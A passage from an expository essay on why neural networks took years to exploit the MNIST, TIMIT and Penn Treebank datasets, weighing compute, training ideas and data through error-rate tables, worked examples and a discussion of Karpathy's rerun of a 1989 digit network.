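The first factor is slightly too high, because the card sped up deforming the images only tenfold. A year later the same group put deformation at 3 to 10 per cent of total computing time on a newer card. Using that share gives 9.7 to 10.2 years, so the correction hardly matters. The factor of 20 is a lower bound, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction.

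Training LeNet-5 took 20 passes through 60,000 images and visited 345,308 connections per image in each pass, or about 4 × 10¹¹ visits. Cireşan and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ weight updates per network, at least 2,400 times as many. If LeNet-5 took two to three days to train, the same machine and software would have needed roughly 13 to 20 years to train one of their networks.

The record would have taken ten years on a 1990s processor, but lesser results would have taken much less time. Networks with up to 12 million weights reportedly got below 1 per cent error after 20 to 30 passes, in less than two hours. Multiplied by 800, that is at most 67 days on the older hardware, so a 1990s laboratory with a good recipe could have brought a plain network to about the level of LeNet-5 in a couple of months. The smallest network in the table, which reached 0.49 per cent, would have taken two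 years. But no one had the recipe, and finding it meant trying several networks. The five in the table took 356.5 hours in total on the card, equivalent to more than 32 years on a 1990s processor.

Cireşan and colleagues thought it would be hard to share the work among many machines, since the weights change after every image and the machines would spend their time exchanging updates. The last missing piece was partly software. Graphics cards had existed for years, but until 2007, when the chip maker NVIDIA released a general programming language for its cards, programmers had to express the network's arithmetic as drawing operations. A few people did so for neural networks around 2005 and got modest speedups.

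The paper concludes that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. It estimates that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that pace, an 800-fold increase takes 10 to 15 years, and the paper's result came 12 years after MNIST's release.

### LeNet-5 was already good

MNIST arguably had an effective method from the start. The 1998 paper that described the dataset also described a neural network, LeNet-5, with an error rate under 1 per cent, and a commercial bank-cheque reader built around LeNet-5 was already reading millions of cheques. If LeNet-5 counts as the method that exploited MNIST, there was no lag, and later work up to 2010 only reduced the error rate by a fraction of a percentage point.

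Convolutional networks made good use of MNIST from the start, so it is the weakest of the five cases of data lying idle. Only plain networks took years to exploit it. In 1998, the best plain network that LeCun and colleagues trained on the ordinary digits, with distorted images, got 2.45 per cent wrong. The 2010 network used the same algorithm and the same 60,000 handwritten digits and got 0.35 per cent wrong, so about six out of every seven mistakes had come from running a small network for a short time.

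The last fraction of a point also matters more than it seems to. If errors on different digits are independent, a program with a 0.8 per cent error rate misreads 3.9 per cent of five-digit amounts, and one with a 0.35 per cent error rate misreads 1.7 per cent. (Real cheque readers can refuse doubtful cases, and LeCun and colleagues thought the refusal rate often more important than the raw error rate.)

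The 2010 record beat its predecessor by only four digits, a margin that deserves suspicion. The previous best was 0.39 per cent, from a convolutional network that Ranzato and colleagues had pretrained layer by layer, and Cireşan and colleagues call their own result "significantly better". Yadav and Bottou explain how to compare two programs on the same test set. Count the digits that only the first program got wrong and those that only the second got wrong, then check whether the first count exceeds the second by at least about 1.7 times the square root of their sum. A difference of four passes this test only if the new network got right every digit that the old one got right. Otherwise, the result could be chance. It is safer to say that by 2010 a big plain network did as well as the best specialised designs.

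### Deformed images: data or an idea?

Cireşan and colleagues trained on more than MNIST. If their network's 12.11 million weights received at least 10¹⁵ updates in total, it saw roughly 80 million images, nearly all of them different. Someone who thinks progress is limited by data could therefore argue that the breakthrough came from a bigger dataset.

The method for warping the images came from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003). Earlier distortions shifted, scaled or slanted the whole digit, but Simard and colleagues wanted to imitate the small tremors of a hand. For every pixel, the program generates a random horizontal and a random vertical movement. It then averages each movement with those of nearby pixels, so that neighbouring points move together, and multiplies the result by a constant that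 sets the strength of the warp.

Suppose a pixel should take its new value from a point 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down. That point lies between four pixels, with grey levels 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower. Three quarters of the way along the upper row the level is 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, and along the lower row it is 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The point is halfway between the two rows, so the pixel's new value is 7. Repeating this for every pixel gives a slightly wobbly version of the digit with the same label.

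The effect on plain networks with one hidden layer depended greatly on how long people could train them. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Experiment | Original images only | Shifted, scaled or slanted copies | Elastic warping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1998: 1,000 hidden neurons, 10–20 passes | 4.5 | 3.8 | not yet invented |
| Simard and colleagues, 2003: 800 hidden neurons, hundreds of passes | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

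In 1998, LeCun and colleagues reported only marginal improvement from adding distorted copies of the training images. Five years later, computers were about 30 times faster, and training on the same kind of copies removed almost a third of the errors. Simard and colleagues had also changed the cost function, which they reported made training faster, so better hardware doesn't fully explain the drop in error rate from 4.5% to 1.6%.

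Faster computers did little more for plain networks without deformed images. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained seven networks with 800 hidden neurons on the original digits and got between 1.72 and 1.91 per cent wrong. With deformation, seven such networks got between 0.62 and 0.72 per cent wrong. In 2019, Yadav and Bottou trained a network of the same size on the original digits and got 1.61 per cent wrong, within one or two test digits of the 2003 result. Deformation also did little for a plain network without more compute, so the two were close to complements here.

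The deformed images can reasonably be called data. Simard and colleagues describe them as a way to get "a training set as large as possible", which they rank as the most important practice, and they conclude that MNIST is too small for most methods to generalise properly. A plain network with millions of weights needed more than 60,000 examples, and Cireşan and colleagues found deformation essential to stop it from overfitting.

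Still, nobody collected new data, and the only new information in a deformed 7 is the programmer's knowledge that a slightly bent 7 is still a 7. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues had already said that their own distortions in effect built some of their knowledge about characters into the training. In 2010, this knowledge also limited the rotation of 1s and 7s to 7.5 degrees, while other digits could turn by up to 15, because a tilted 1 looks like a 7. Warping also can't produce a style of writing that isn't in the collection. Many of the digits LeNet-5 got wrong were easy for people to read but written in styles rare in the training set, and only more writers could have supplied those styles.

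Deformation therefore counts as an idea rather than a new dataset, and it takes a lot of computation. Deforming the training set once took 93 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the network needed far more passes to benefit. *Fast, simple and accurate handwritten digit classification* (2014) reports that a different, shallow kind of network, trained on ten times as many images, needed more than 20,000 hidden neurons to get its error rate below 0.7 per cent. Part of that network's training time grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

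Better network designs can replace deformation of the training images. Yadav and Bottou trained two mid-2010s convolutional designs, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on only the original 60,000 images. Their error rates were 0.37 and 0.41 per cent, about the same as the 2010 record given the size of the test set. The original images were too few for a big plain network but enough for these designs, though neither would have been practical on a 1990s processor.

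### Rerunning 1989

Cireşan and colleagues used both more computing power and a recent idea, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. A rerun by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separates the effects of ideas and data more clearly. In 2022 he rebuilt the 1989 Bell Labs zip-code network, an ancestor of LeNet-5 with about 9,760 weights. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while his copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop.

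The copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, against 102 in the original paper. Karpathy then kept the network's size and its 7,291 training images and added later methods one after another:

- A modern cost function removed all the errors on the training images but raised the test mistakes to 87, a plain case of overfitting.
- A modern rule for setting the size of each weight's adjustment brought them down to 72.
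- Shifting the images by up to one pixel in any direction, with 60 passes instead of 23, brought them down to 43.
- Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training to limit overfitting, together with the max(0, *z*) non-linearity and 80 passes, brought them down to 32.

He also went back to the 1989 methods and gave them about seven times as many training images. Finally he combined the two changes.

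| Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | 1989 methods | Later methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,291 training images | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 training images | 54 | 24 |

On these figures, applying 33 years of ideas to the 1989 network removed more mistakes than training it on seven times the data. More data alone leaves 66 per cent of the mistakes, and later methods alone leave 39 per cent. If the two effects multiplied, using both would leave 82 × 0.66 × 0.39 ≈ 21 mistakes, which is close to the actual 24. Data and ideas were partial substitutes in this small network, and either could have improved it in 1989.

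Both the later methods and the larger dataset needed more compute. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation and showed the network 23 × 7,291 ≈ 168,000 examples. The later methods took 80 passes, about 3.5 times as many examples, so a run in 1989 would have lasted ten days or more. The larger dataset took 100 passes through 50,000 images, or 5 million examples. That is about 30 times the original number and would have taken around three months on the same workstation, so 50,000 labelled digits would have been hard to use in full in 1989. More compute alone did little, since Karpathy found that extra passes in the original set-up brought no substantial improvement.

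His largest single gain came from shifting the images, a simple form of deformation. If deformed images count as data, 29 of the 50 mistakes that he removed with ideas should be credited to data instead. The rerun therefore supports ranking ideas above data only for readers who accept the previous section's argument.

Karpathy believed that the original images were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and drew a random sample with as many digits as the original set. MNIST digits are cleaner than the original zip code digits. About 2 per cent of the characters in the Bell Labs test set, some 40 digits, were damaged, and LeCun, Jackel and colleagues thought that these limited the accuracy anyone could reach. Error counts of 32 and 24 would probably have been impossible on the original images, and the later methods would have looked somewhat less impressive.

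The test set is also small. By the statistical test Yadav and Bottou describe, the drops from 82 errors to 54 and from 82 to 32 are too big to be chance, whichever digits the networks got wrong, but the drop from 32 to 24 might be. Karpathy also watched the test errors while choosing what to add, which tends to make the later methods look a little better than they are.

He kept the network small so that it would read a digit as fast as the 1989 one. He expected that further progress would need a bigger network and that, if sent back to 1989, he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. The rerun measures what ideas and data could do with a network of fixed size, while Cireşan and colleagues showed how much could be gained by making the network larger.

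### MNIST after the records

Error rates soon had little room left to fall. In 2011 a committee of seven of the big plain networks, each trained on digits of a different width, made 31 mistakes. According to *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016), a committee of convolutional networks had reached an error rate of 0.23 per cent in 2012 and still held the record. In 2019 the best model that Yadav and Bottou tried misclassified 0.24 per cent of the familiar test digits and 0.32 per cent of the 50,000 they had reconstructed. Scores this low differ by a handful of digits, and people would disagree about many of them.

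MNIST is now mostly a teaching example and a quick check that a new method works. Nielsen's textbook uses it to teach, and *Quantitative Digital Microscopy with Deep Learning* (2020) uses it to introduce neural networks to people who study microscope images, with a network design by Cireşan and colleagues that classifies 99.34 per cent of the digits correctly. Some researchers study the digits themselves. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits* (2023) lists the published error rates below 0.5 per cent and proposes a way to find and remove the ambiguous images. It assumes that part of the remaining error comes from the dataset, which makes MNIST a poor place to look for further gains from any of the three inputs.

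## TIMIT: learning to train deep networks

Plain networks on MNIST mostly lacked computing power. It is harder to tell what was missing for TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences read by American speakers, because training methods and computers improved at the same time. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported a phone error rate of 17.7 per cent, which they believed to be the lowest on record. The lag is 22 years from the full release in 1990, or 24 years from the prototype in 1988.

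### Five hours of speech

According to Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993), in *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*, the designers kept the collection small because making one takes a great deal of labour, and they tried to include a wide range of speakers and sounds. Most of the speakers worked at Texas Instruments, and 70 per cent were men. Each sat in a noise-isolated booth and read ten sentences from a screen, which took about 30 seconds in all. Two of the sentences were the same for everyone and were meant to bring out regional accents. The other eight came from two pools. MIT composed 450 sentences to cover as many pairs of neighbouring sounds as possible, and Texas Instruments picked 1,890 from existing texts for variety.

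Transcribers at MIT labelled the sounds with 61 symbols. In one woman's recording, the "sh" of "she" runs from sample 7,470 to sample 9,840, or about 0.15 seconds at 16,000 samples a second.

The 1990 disc assigns 462 speakers to training and 168 to testing. Researchers normally drop the two shared sentences, because the test speakers read them too. That leaves 3,696 training sentences, a little over three hours of speech. Most well-known results use a "core" test set of 192 sentences by 24 speakers, and some use all 1,344 test sentences.

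The phone error rate compares the program's list of speech sounds with the transcriber's. If the transcriber heard *sh iy hh ae d* ("she had") and the program outputs *s iy ae d d*, the program has substituted *s* for *sh*, deleted *hh* and inserted an extra *d*. That is three errors on five sounds, or a phone error rate of 60 per cent.

### Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures

For about two decades the best speech recognisers were variations on one design, the hidden Markov model. In outline, it works like this:

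1. The program describes the recording with a list of numbers, often 39, for every hundredth of a second (a frame). The numbers summarise how the sound's energy is spread across pitches and how that is changing.
2. The model represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the speaker either stays in a state or moves on, and the model holds a probability for each. The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which one the speaker is in.
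3. For each state *s*, a Gaussian mixture gives the likelihood *p*(*x*|*s*) of any list of numbers *x*. It is a weighted sum of bell curves, each centred on a typical way that state can sound.
4. To transcribe a recording, the program looks for the path through the states that maximises the product over all frames of *P*(*s*ₜ|*s*ₜ₋₁) × *p*(*x*ₜ|*s*ₜ). It also takes into account how often one sound follows another.
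5. Training alternates between two jobs. The program estimates which frames belong to which state, then refits the bell curves and probabilities to those frames, and repeats.

Better versions keep a separate chain for each sound in each context, because a "t" after "s" sounds different from a "t" after "n". The resulting models have thousands of states.

Laboratories could easily split the training of such a system among many computers, and by the 2000s they had spent decades refining it. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), a joint article by research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, Hinton, Deng and colleagues describe the design as so successful that new methods struggled to beat it. But they point out that bell curves describe some shapes inefficiently. A few numbers define the surface of a sphere, but covering it takes a great many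 simple bell curves. They argue that speech has a similarly simple underlying structure, because a speaker controls only a few moving parts.

A neural network can replace the mixture in step 3. It takes several neighbouring frames and outputs a probability for each state, which the program converts into the likelihood the rest of the system needs. Researchers tried this around 1990 with one hidden layer. It worked, but the gain was too small to displace the mixtures.

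### The scores from 1989 to 2018

Published scores aren't always directly comparable, because researchers used different test sentences and different scoring. In 1989 Kai-Fu Lee and Hsiao-Wuen Hon reported an error rate of 33.9 per cent on 160 sentences from an earlier split of the data, which the 1990 disc replaced. They also introduced the custom of merging the 61 symbols into 39 classes for scoring, so that confusing two nearly identical sounds doesn't count as an error. Merging lowers the error rate considerably. Lamel and Gauvain's system in *High performance speaker-independent phone recognition using CDHMM* (1993) got 32.8 per cent wrong on the 61 symbols, but its error rate on the 39 classes is usually given as 27.1 per cent.

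Progress was slow for a long time after that. In 1998 Andrew Halberstadt and James Glass reached an error rate of 24.4 per cent by combining several classifiers. Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber matched that result, to within the margin of chance, with a single neural network in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008). The error rate then fell by almost ten percentage points in a decade. Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka achieved the lowest error rate in the table in *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018) by averaging the outputs of several networks trained only on TIMIT.

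| Year | System | Phone error rate (per cent) | Test sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Lee and Hon: hidden Markov model | 33.9 | 160, earlier split |
| 1993 | Lamel and Gauvain: hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures | 27.1 | Complete set |
| 1994 | Tony Robinson: recurrent neural network with hidden Markov model | 26.1 | Core set |
| 1998 | Halberstadt and Glass: committee of classifiers | 24.4 | Core set |
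| 2008 | Fernández and colleagues: one recurrent network | 24.6 | Core set |
| 2009 | Four-layer network with pretraining | 23.0 | Core set |
| 2012 | Eight-layer network with pretraining | 20.7 | Core set |
| 2013 | Graves and colleagues: three-layer recurrent network | 17.7 | Core set |
| 2018 | Vaněk and colleagues: several recurrent networks | 14.8 | Core set |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The core set contains roughly 7,000 speech sounds, so an error rate near 24 per cent has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The actual margin is probably wider, because the sounds come from only 24 people, and a program that does badly on one sentence from a speaker will tend to do badly on that speaker's other sentences.

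Robinson's 1994 recurrent neural network came within two points of the best TIMIT score of the next fifteen years, only four years after the dataset's full release. If that counts as using TIMIT well, the lag between dataset and method was short. But recurrent networks fell out of favour because they were hard to train, and speech researchers took nearly twenty years to return to them in earnest.

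### Pretraining one layer at a time

The fall in error rates began in 2009, when Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton added layers to an ordinary network. Their network had four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. It took 11 frames of 39 numbers each as input and classified them into one of 183 states, three for each of the 61 symbols. It had 13.2 million weights, about twelve for each of the roughly 1.1 million frames in the training sentences, so it might memorise the data. The error signal might also fade on its way back through the layers, as described earlier.

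Their answer was to pretrain the layers one at a time without using any labels. Each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below, through a method called a restricted Boltzmann machine:

1. Set the inputs to a real example from the training data.
2. For each hidden neuron, compute a probability of switching on, σ(*b* + Σ*v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ), where *v*ᵢ are the inputs, *w*ᵢ the weights and *b* a constant. Switch the neuron on or off at random with that probability.
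3. Run the weights backwards to reconstruct the inputs from the hidden neurons.
4. Compute the hidden neurons again from the reconstruction.
5. Change each weight by ε × (how often its input and its neuron are on together in the data, minus how often they are on together in the reconstruction), where ε is a small step size.

If an input and a neuron are on together in 60 per cent of real examples but 40 per cent of reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.2 times the learning rate. The weights stop changing, on average, when each pair is on together as often in the reconstructions as in the data. The hidden neurons' outputs then become the training data for the next layer. After training the last hidden layer, the researchers added an output layer and trained the whole network on the labels with backpropagation.

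In his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton gave two reasons why pretraining helped. Backpropagation starts from features that are already meaningful, so it only has to make small adjustments. Most of the information in the weights also comes from the sounds rather than the labels, so the network is less likely to memorise the labels.

Pretraining helped modestly on TIMIT. Hinton and colleagues list an error rate of 23.4 per cent for a six-layer network with random starting weights and 22.4 per cent with pretraining. The network without pretraining had already beaten the 1998 committee by a point. Feeding the networks a less processed description of the sound helped more, lowering the error rate by another 1.7 points to 20.7 per cent. Engineers had designed the usual 39 numbers for bell curves, which work best when the numbers are uncorrelated, and the processing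 that produces them throws away detail.

The older approach was also still improving. At about the same time, a system with Gaussian mixtures reached an error rate of 21.7 per cent on the core set, better than the pretrained network with the usual inputs, by applying techniques its builders had developed for larger vocabularies. In 2012, deep networks were only one point ahead of the best traditional system on TIMIT.

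### Doing without pretraining

Pretraining soon turned out to be unnecessary for large collections of labelled speech. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) explain that it had mainly helped there by bringing the starting weights to about the right size. Researchers can do that directly by choosing random weights large enough to keep the error signal from vanishing and small enough to keep it from exploding. The very wide layers in Cireşan and colleagues' MNIST networks had a similar effect.

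Later experiments suggest that the max(0, *z*) function and dropout could replace pretraining on TIMIT, even with only three hours of labelled speech. In *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task*, Michálek and Vaněk (2018) trained a pretrained network of the older kind ten times and got an average error rate of 17.04 per cent. Their best ordinary network without pretraining, which used both techniques, averaged 16.91 per cent. The difference of 0.13 points is less than the variation between runs, so the two networks were about equally good.

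So pretraining was one of several ways to train a deep network, and it happened to be the one people found first. Deng and colleagues say the original recipe rested on intuitive guesses with little evidence for each choice, and that training was so slow, even on graphics cards, that nobody could run the experiments to find out which parts mattered. TIMIT was supposed to be the small, convenient test, but Hinton and colleagues could not train all 192 combinations of the eight depths, four layer widths and six input lengths they considered.

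### Networks with a memory

An ordinary network sees a fixed window of frames. A recurrent network reads the frames in order and carries a summary *h*ₜ from each frame to the next:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W**x*ₜ + *U**h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

Here *x*ₜ is the current frame, *W* and *U* are grids of weights, and tanh squashes each value to between −1 and 1. One second of speech is 100 frames, so during training an error signal has to pass back through 100 steps to connect a sound with something heard a second earlier. If each step shrinks the signal by 10 per cent, less than one part in 30,000 is left.

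The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a memory cell *c*ₜ with a simpler update. In the version that Graves and colleagues used, it is

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ tanh(*W**x*ₜ + *U**h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

At each frame, the network computes a forget gate *f*ₜ and an input gate *i*ₜ, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. If *f*ₜ stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of the signal survives 100 steps. A third gate controls how much of the memory passes to the rest of the network. In a bidirectional network, one set of cells processes the recording forwards and another backwards. This suits speech because how people pronounce a sound depends on the sound that follows.

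Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), from 2006, removes the need to tell the network which frame belongs to which sound. At each frame the network gives a probability to every speech sound and to a "blank", which means no output. A rule then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks. Suppose a recording has three frames and the correct transcription is *a b*. Five sequences reduce to it, and the program multiplies the network's probabilities along each of them (the numbers here are invented):

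| Sequence | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| a, a, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| a, b, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| a, blank, b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| blank, a, b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| a, b, blank | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |

The sum, 0.519, is the probability of the correct transcription, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. Real recordings have hundreds of frames, so there are far too many sequences to list, but a standard algorithm computes the sum efficiently.

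### Stacking the layers

By 2008, Fernández and colleagues had trained a bidirectional LSTM with CTC. Their network had one hidden layer in each direction and 183,080 weights, and its phoneme error rate was 24.6 per cent. Five years later, Graves and colleagues tried stacking several such layers.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Passes through the data | Phone error rate (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
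| 1 layer, 250 cells each way | 0.8 | 82 | 23.9 |
| 1 layer, 622 cells each way | 3.8 | 87 | 23.0 |
| 2 layers, 250 cells each way | 2.3 | 55 | 21.0 |
| 3 layers, 250 cells each way | 3.8 | 124 | 18.6 |
| 5 layers, 250 cells each way | 6.8 | 150 | 18.4 |
| 3 layers, 421 cells, forwards only | 3.8 | 115 | 19.6 |
| 3 layers, ordinary tanh neurons instead of LSTM | 3.7 | 107 | 37.6 |

The second and fourth rows give the most informative comparison. Both networks have 3.8 million weights, so a pass through the data takes about the same amount of computation. Going from one layer to three cut the error rate by 4.4 points with about 40 per cent more passes, while nearly quintupling the weights of a one-layer network cut it by only 0.9. Using more computing power on a wider network would not have achieved this, so most of the gain came from the simple idea of adding layers.

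The 17.7 per cent record relied on a "transducer", which adds a second network that predicts each speech sound from the ones before it. A three-layer transducer got 18.3 per cent with random starting weights, and starting from separately trained parts lowered that to 17.7. This was also pretraining, though it used TIMIT's own transcriptions.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Graves and colleagues ran each experiment once. When Michálek and Vaněk trained their best LSTM network ten times, the error rate ranged from 15.02 to 15.84 per cent, so differences of a few tenths in the table could be due to chance. The 37.6 per cent for ordinary neurons exaggerates the LSTM's advantage, since that network failed to learn with the regularisation that the others had. Robinson's recurrent network, which had no LSTM cells, had done far better than that in 1994.

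Many of the techniques behind these results existed by the late 1990s. Graves and colleagues limited overfitting with weight noise, small random changes to the weights during training, and cite a 1996 paper for it. LSTM and bidirectional networks date from 1997. CTC is from 2006, but a network could have learned without it, because TIMIT's transcribers had marked the boundaries of every sound by hand. Vaněk and colleagues reached their 14.8 per cent without CTC, using LSTM networks in place of the bell curves in a hidden Markov model, a combination that was possible in principle in the late 1990s. The LSTM also didn't need much redesign. In 2015 Klaus Greff and colleagues compared eight variants and found none that was significantly better than the standard one.

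By 1997, then, the main thing left to discover was that stacking LSTM layers worked. Finding this out would have taken a long time, because a researcher would have needed to train several such networks, and even one would have trained very slowly on a 1990s workstation.

### Larger collections of speech

Someone who thinks data limits progress would object that TIMIT is weak evidence against that view. Speech recognition became useful because of much larger datasets, and Hinton and colleagues warn that improvements on TIMIT don't always carry over to harder tasks.

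Changing the method brought big gains on larger collections. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, a deep network trained on 309 hours got 18.5 per cent of words wrong, against 27.4 per cent for a Gaussian mixture system trained on the same data. A more elaborate mixture system needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much data, to reach 18.6 per cent. Switchboard also dates from the early 1990s, long before these deep networks.

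Depth mattered there too. On another test set, a network with one very wide hidden layer got 22.4 per cent of words wrong, while one with seven narrower layers and the same number of weights got 17.1 per cent wrong. Pretraining reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point.

More labelled speech helped once the method was good, but more unlabelled speech made almost no difference with the methods of 2012. In Microsoft's experiments with spoken searches, adding 24 hours of labelled recordings to the original 24 raised the share of sentences the network got entirely right from 69.6 to 71.7 per cent. Using the same extra recordings without their labels, for pretraining only, raised it to 69.8.

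In 2020 researchers at Facebook trained a network called wav2vec 2.0 on a large set of audiobook recordings without transcripts. They hid parts of the audio and had the network pick out what belonged in the gaps. After further training on TIMIT's labelled sentences, the network had a phone error rate of about 8 per cent, little more than half the lowest rate achieved by training on TIMIT alone.

The wav2vec 2.0 result is the strongest evidence that TIMIT was too small. Better methods and faster computers cut the 1998 error rate of 24.4 per cent by about two fifths without any new recordings, and wav2vec 2.0 removed about another quarter of the 1998 errors. But wav2vec 2.0 also used a new training task and far more computation, and its extra audio had no labels, which made it cheap to collect. The Microsoft result suggests that extra unlabelled recordings would have been little use to the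 researchers of 2012 without the new task.

### What the four groups blamed

Hinton and colleagues attribute the delay to hardware and learning algorithms, saying that neither was good enough two decades earlier to train networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of data.

They are probably right about hardware. Graphics cards sped up their training by a factor of between 10 and 100, but training on three hours of speech was still too slow for them to explore all the designs they had in mind. The claim about algorithms needs more qualification. Hinton's group had a reason to stress pretraining because it had developed the method. Yet they acknowledge in the same article that most of the gain came from letting the networks see neighbouring frames and having them predict thousands of context-dependent states. They also say that choosing the starting weights carefully shortens training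 by about as much as pretraining does. That fits Hinton's later list of reasons, which includes bad starting weights as a mistake rather than a missing invention.

Their explanation leaves out habit. For years, researchers fed neural networks the 39 numbers per frame that suited models built from bell curves, and switching to a cruder description of the sound improved results more than pretraining did. Researchers also gave up on recurrent networks at a time when Robinson's was nearly as good as anything else available. Faster computers would have made these mistakes easier to discover, but researchers could have tested some of these choices on the computers of the 1990s.

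A year later, Deng and colleagues also credited deep learning's success in speech to more training data and better software engineering. That is fair for the large commercial systems, but these factors can't explain the fall in error rate from 24.4 to 14.8 per cent on TIMIT, where everyone trained on the same 3,696 sentences.

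## Penn Treebank: learning from a small corpus without memorising it

The first single neural network to predict the Penn Treebank's text really well, in 2014, had about 70 weights for every word it trained on, compared with about twelve for each frame of speech in the pretrained TIMIT network of 2009. Seventy weights per word is more than enough to store the text instead of learning from it. The treebank was on CD-ROM by September 1993, so the lag was 21 years. For much of that time, the main thing missing was a way to train a network that large without overfitting.

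### How the treebank was made

In the first phase of the treebank, Marcus and colleagues included chapters by Mark Twain and Willa Cather, government advice on canning vegetables, IBM manuals and news reports about terrorism in South America. The largest part was about 3.1 million words of Dow Jones newswire stories. Annotators marked the parts of speech in all of these stories and the sentence structure in nearly 1.1 million words of them. Neural network researchers mostly use a portion of about 1.1 million words, made up of *Wall Street Journal* stories.

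A computer program made the first guess at each annotation and a person corrected it. In an early experiment, correcting the program's part-of-speech labels took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while labelling from scratch took 44. The annotators also disagreed with each other less when correcting (4.1 per cent of words against 7.2). For sentence structure, the program produced fragments of a tree and the annotators joined them up with a mouse. The result, for part of one sentence, looks like this:

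(S (NP Battle-tested industrial managers here) always (VP buck up (NP nervous newcomers)))

S marks a sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. Trained annotators corrected about 750 words an hour, so 1.1 million words took roughly 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work for one person. A treebank ten times as large would have taken about seven person-years, which is a lot for a university project but not for a government or a large company.

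People who wrote parsers (programs that work out the structure of a sentence) used the Penn Treebank with hardly any delay. Marcus told his funders in 1993 that about half the papers at a workshop on large text corpora that summer had used his group's material. Neural networks that exploited the corpus came much later.

### Predicting the next word

Researchers also use the treebank's text, without its annotation, to train and test language models, which, at each point in a text, give a probability to every word that might come next. The standard version has about 930,000 words for training, 74,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing. It has no capital letters, numbers or punctuation, and a single symbol replaces every word outside a list of 10,000.

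Researchers kept the corpus small by choice. Any newspaper text would have worked for this task, and the treebank itself contained another two million words of newswire. In *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, Mikolov and Zweig (2012) chose the small standard version so that they could compare their results with earlier ones and test many settings quickly.

The usual score is perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually occur in a test text of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N, then

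perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a test text has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 10,000. A model that gives zero probability to a word that does occur has infinite perplexity, however well it does on the rest.

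That last property causes trouble for the oldest kind of language model, the n-gram model, which counts. To predict the word after *h*, where *h* is the last few words, it computes

*P*(*w*|*h*) = *C*(*h*, *w*) / *C*(*h*)

where *C* is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. If "New York Stock" occurs 50 times and "Exchange" follows it 45 times, the probability of "Exchange" is 0.9. But 10,000 words can form 10²⁰ different five-word sequences and the training text contains fewer than a million, so many perfectly ordinary sequences in the test text never occur in training. Smoothing fixes this by taking a little probability from sequences the model has counted and giving it to others, based on counts of shorter sequences.

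In the talk *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (2012), Tomas Mikolov of Brno University of Technology reported a perplexity of 165.2 for a model of three-word sequences with simple smoothing. A model of five-word sequences with Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best kind, scored 141.2. Adding a cache, which raises the probability of recently used words, lowered this to 125.7. A general-purpose file compression program scored 131.1, better than the best plain counting method, although it was not designed as a language model.

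### Mikolov's recurrent networks

Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so a model that has often seen "the dog barked" learns nothing from it about puppies. A neural network can give similar words similar internal numbers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built such models around 2001, but the models used a fixed number of preceding words and were very slow to train. Mikolov used a recurrent network, which has no fixed limit on how many preceding words it can use.

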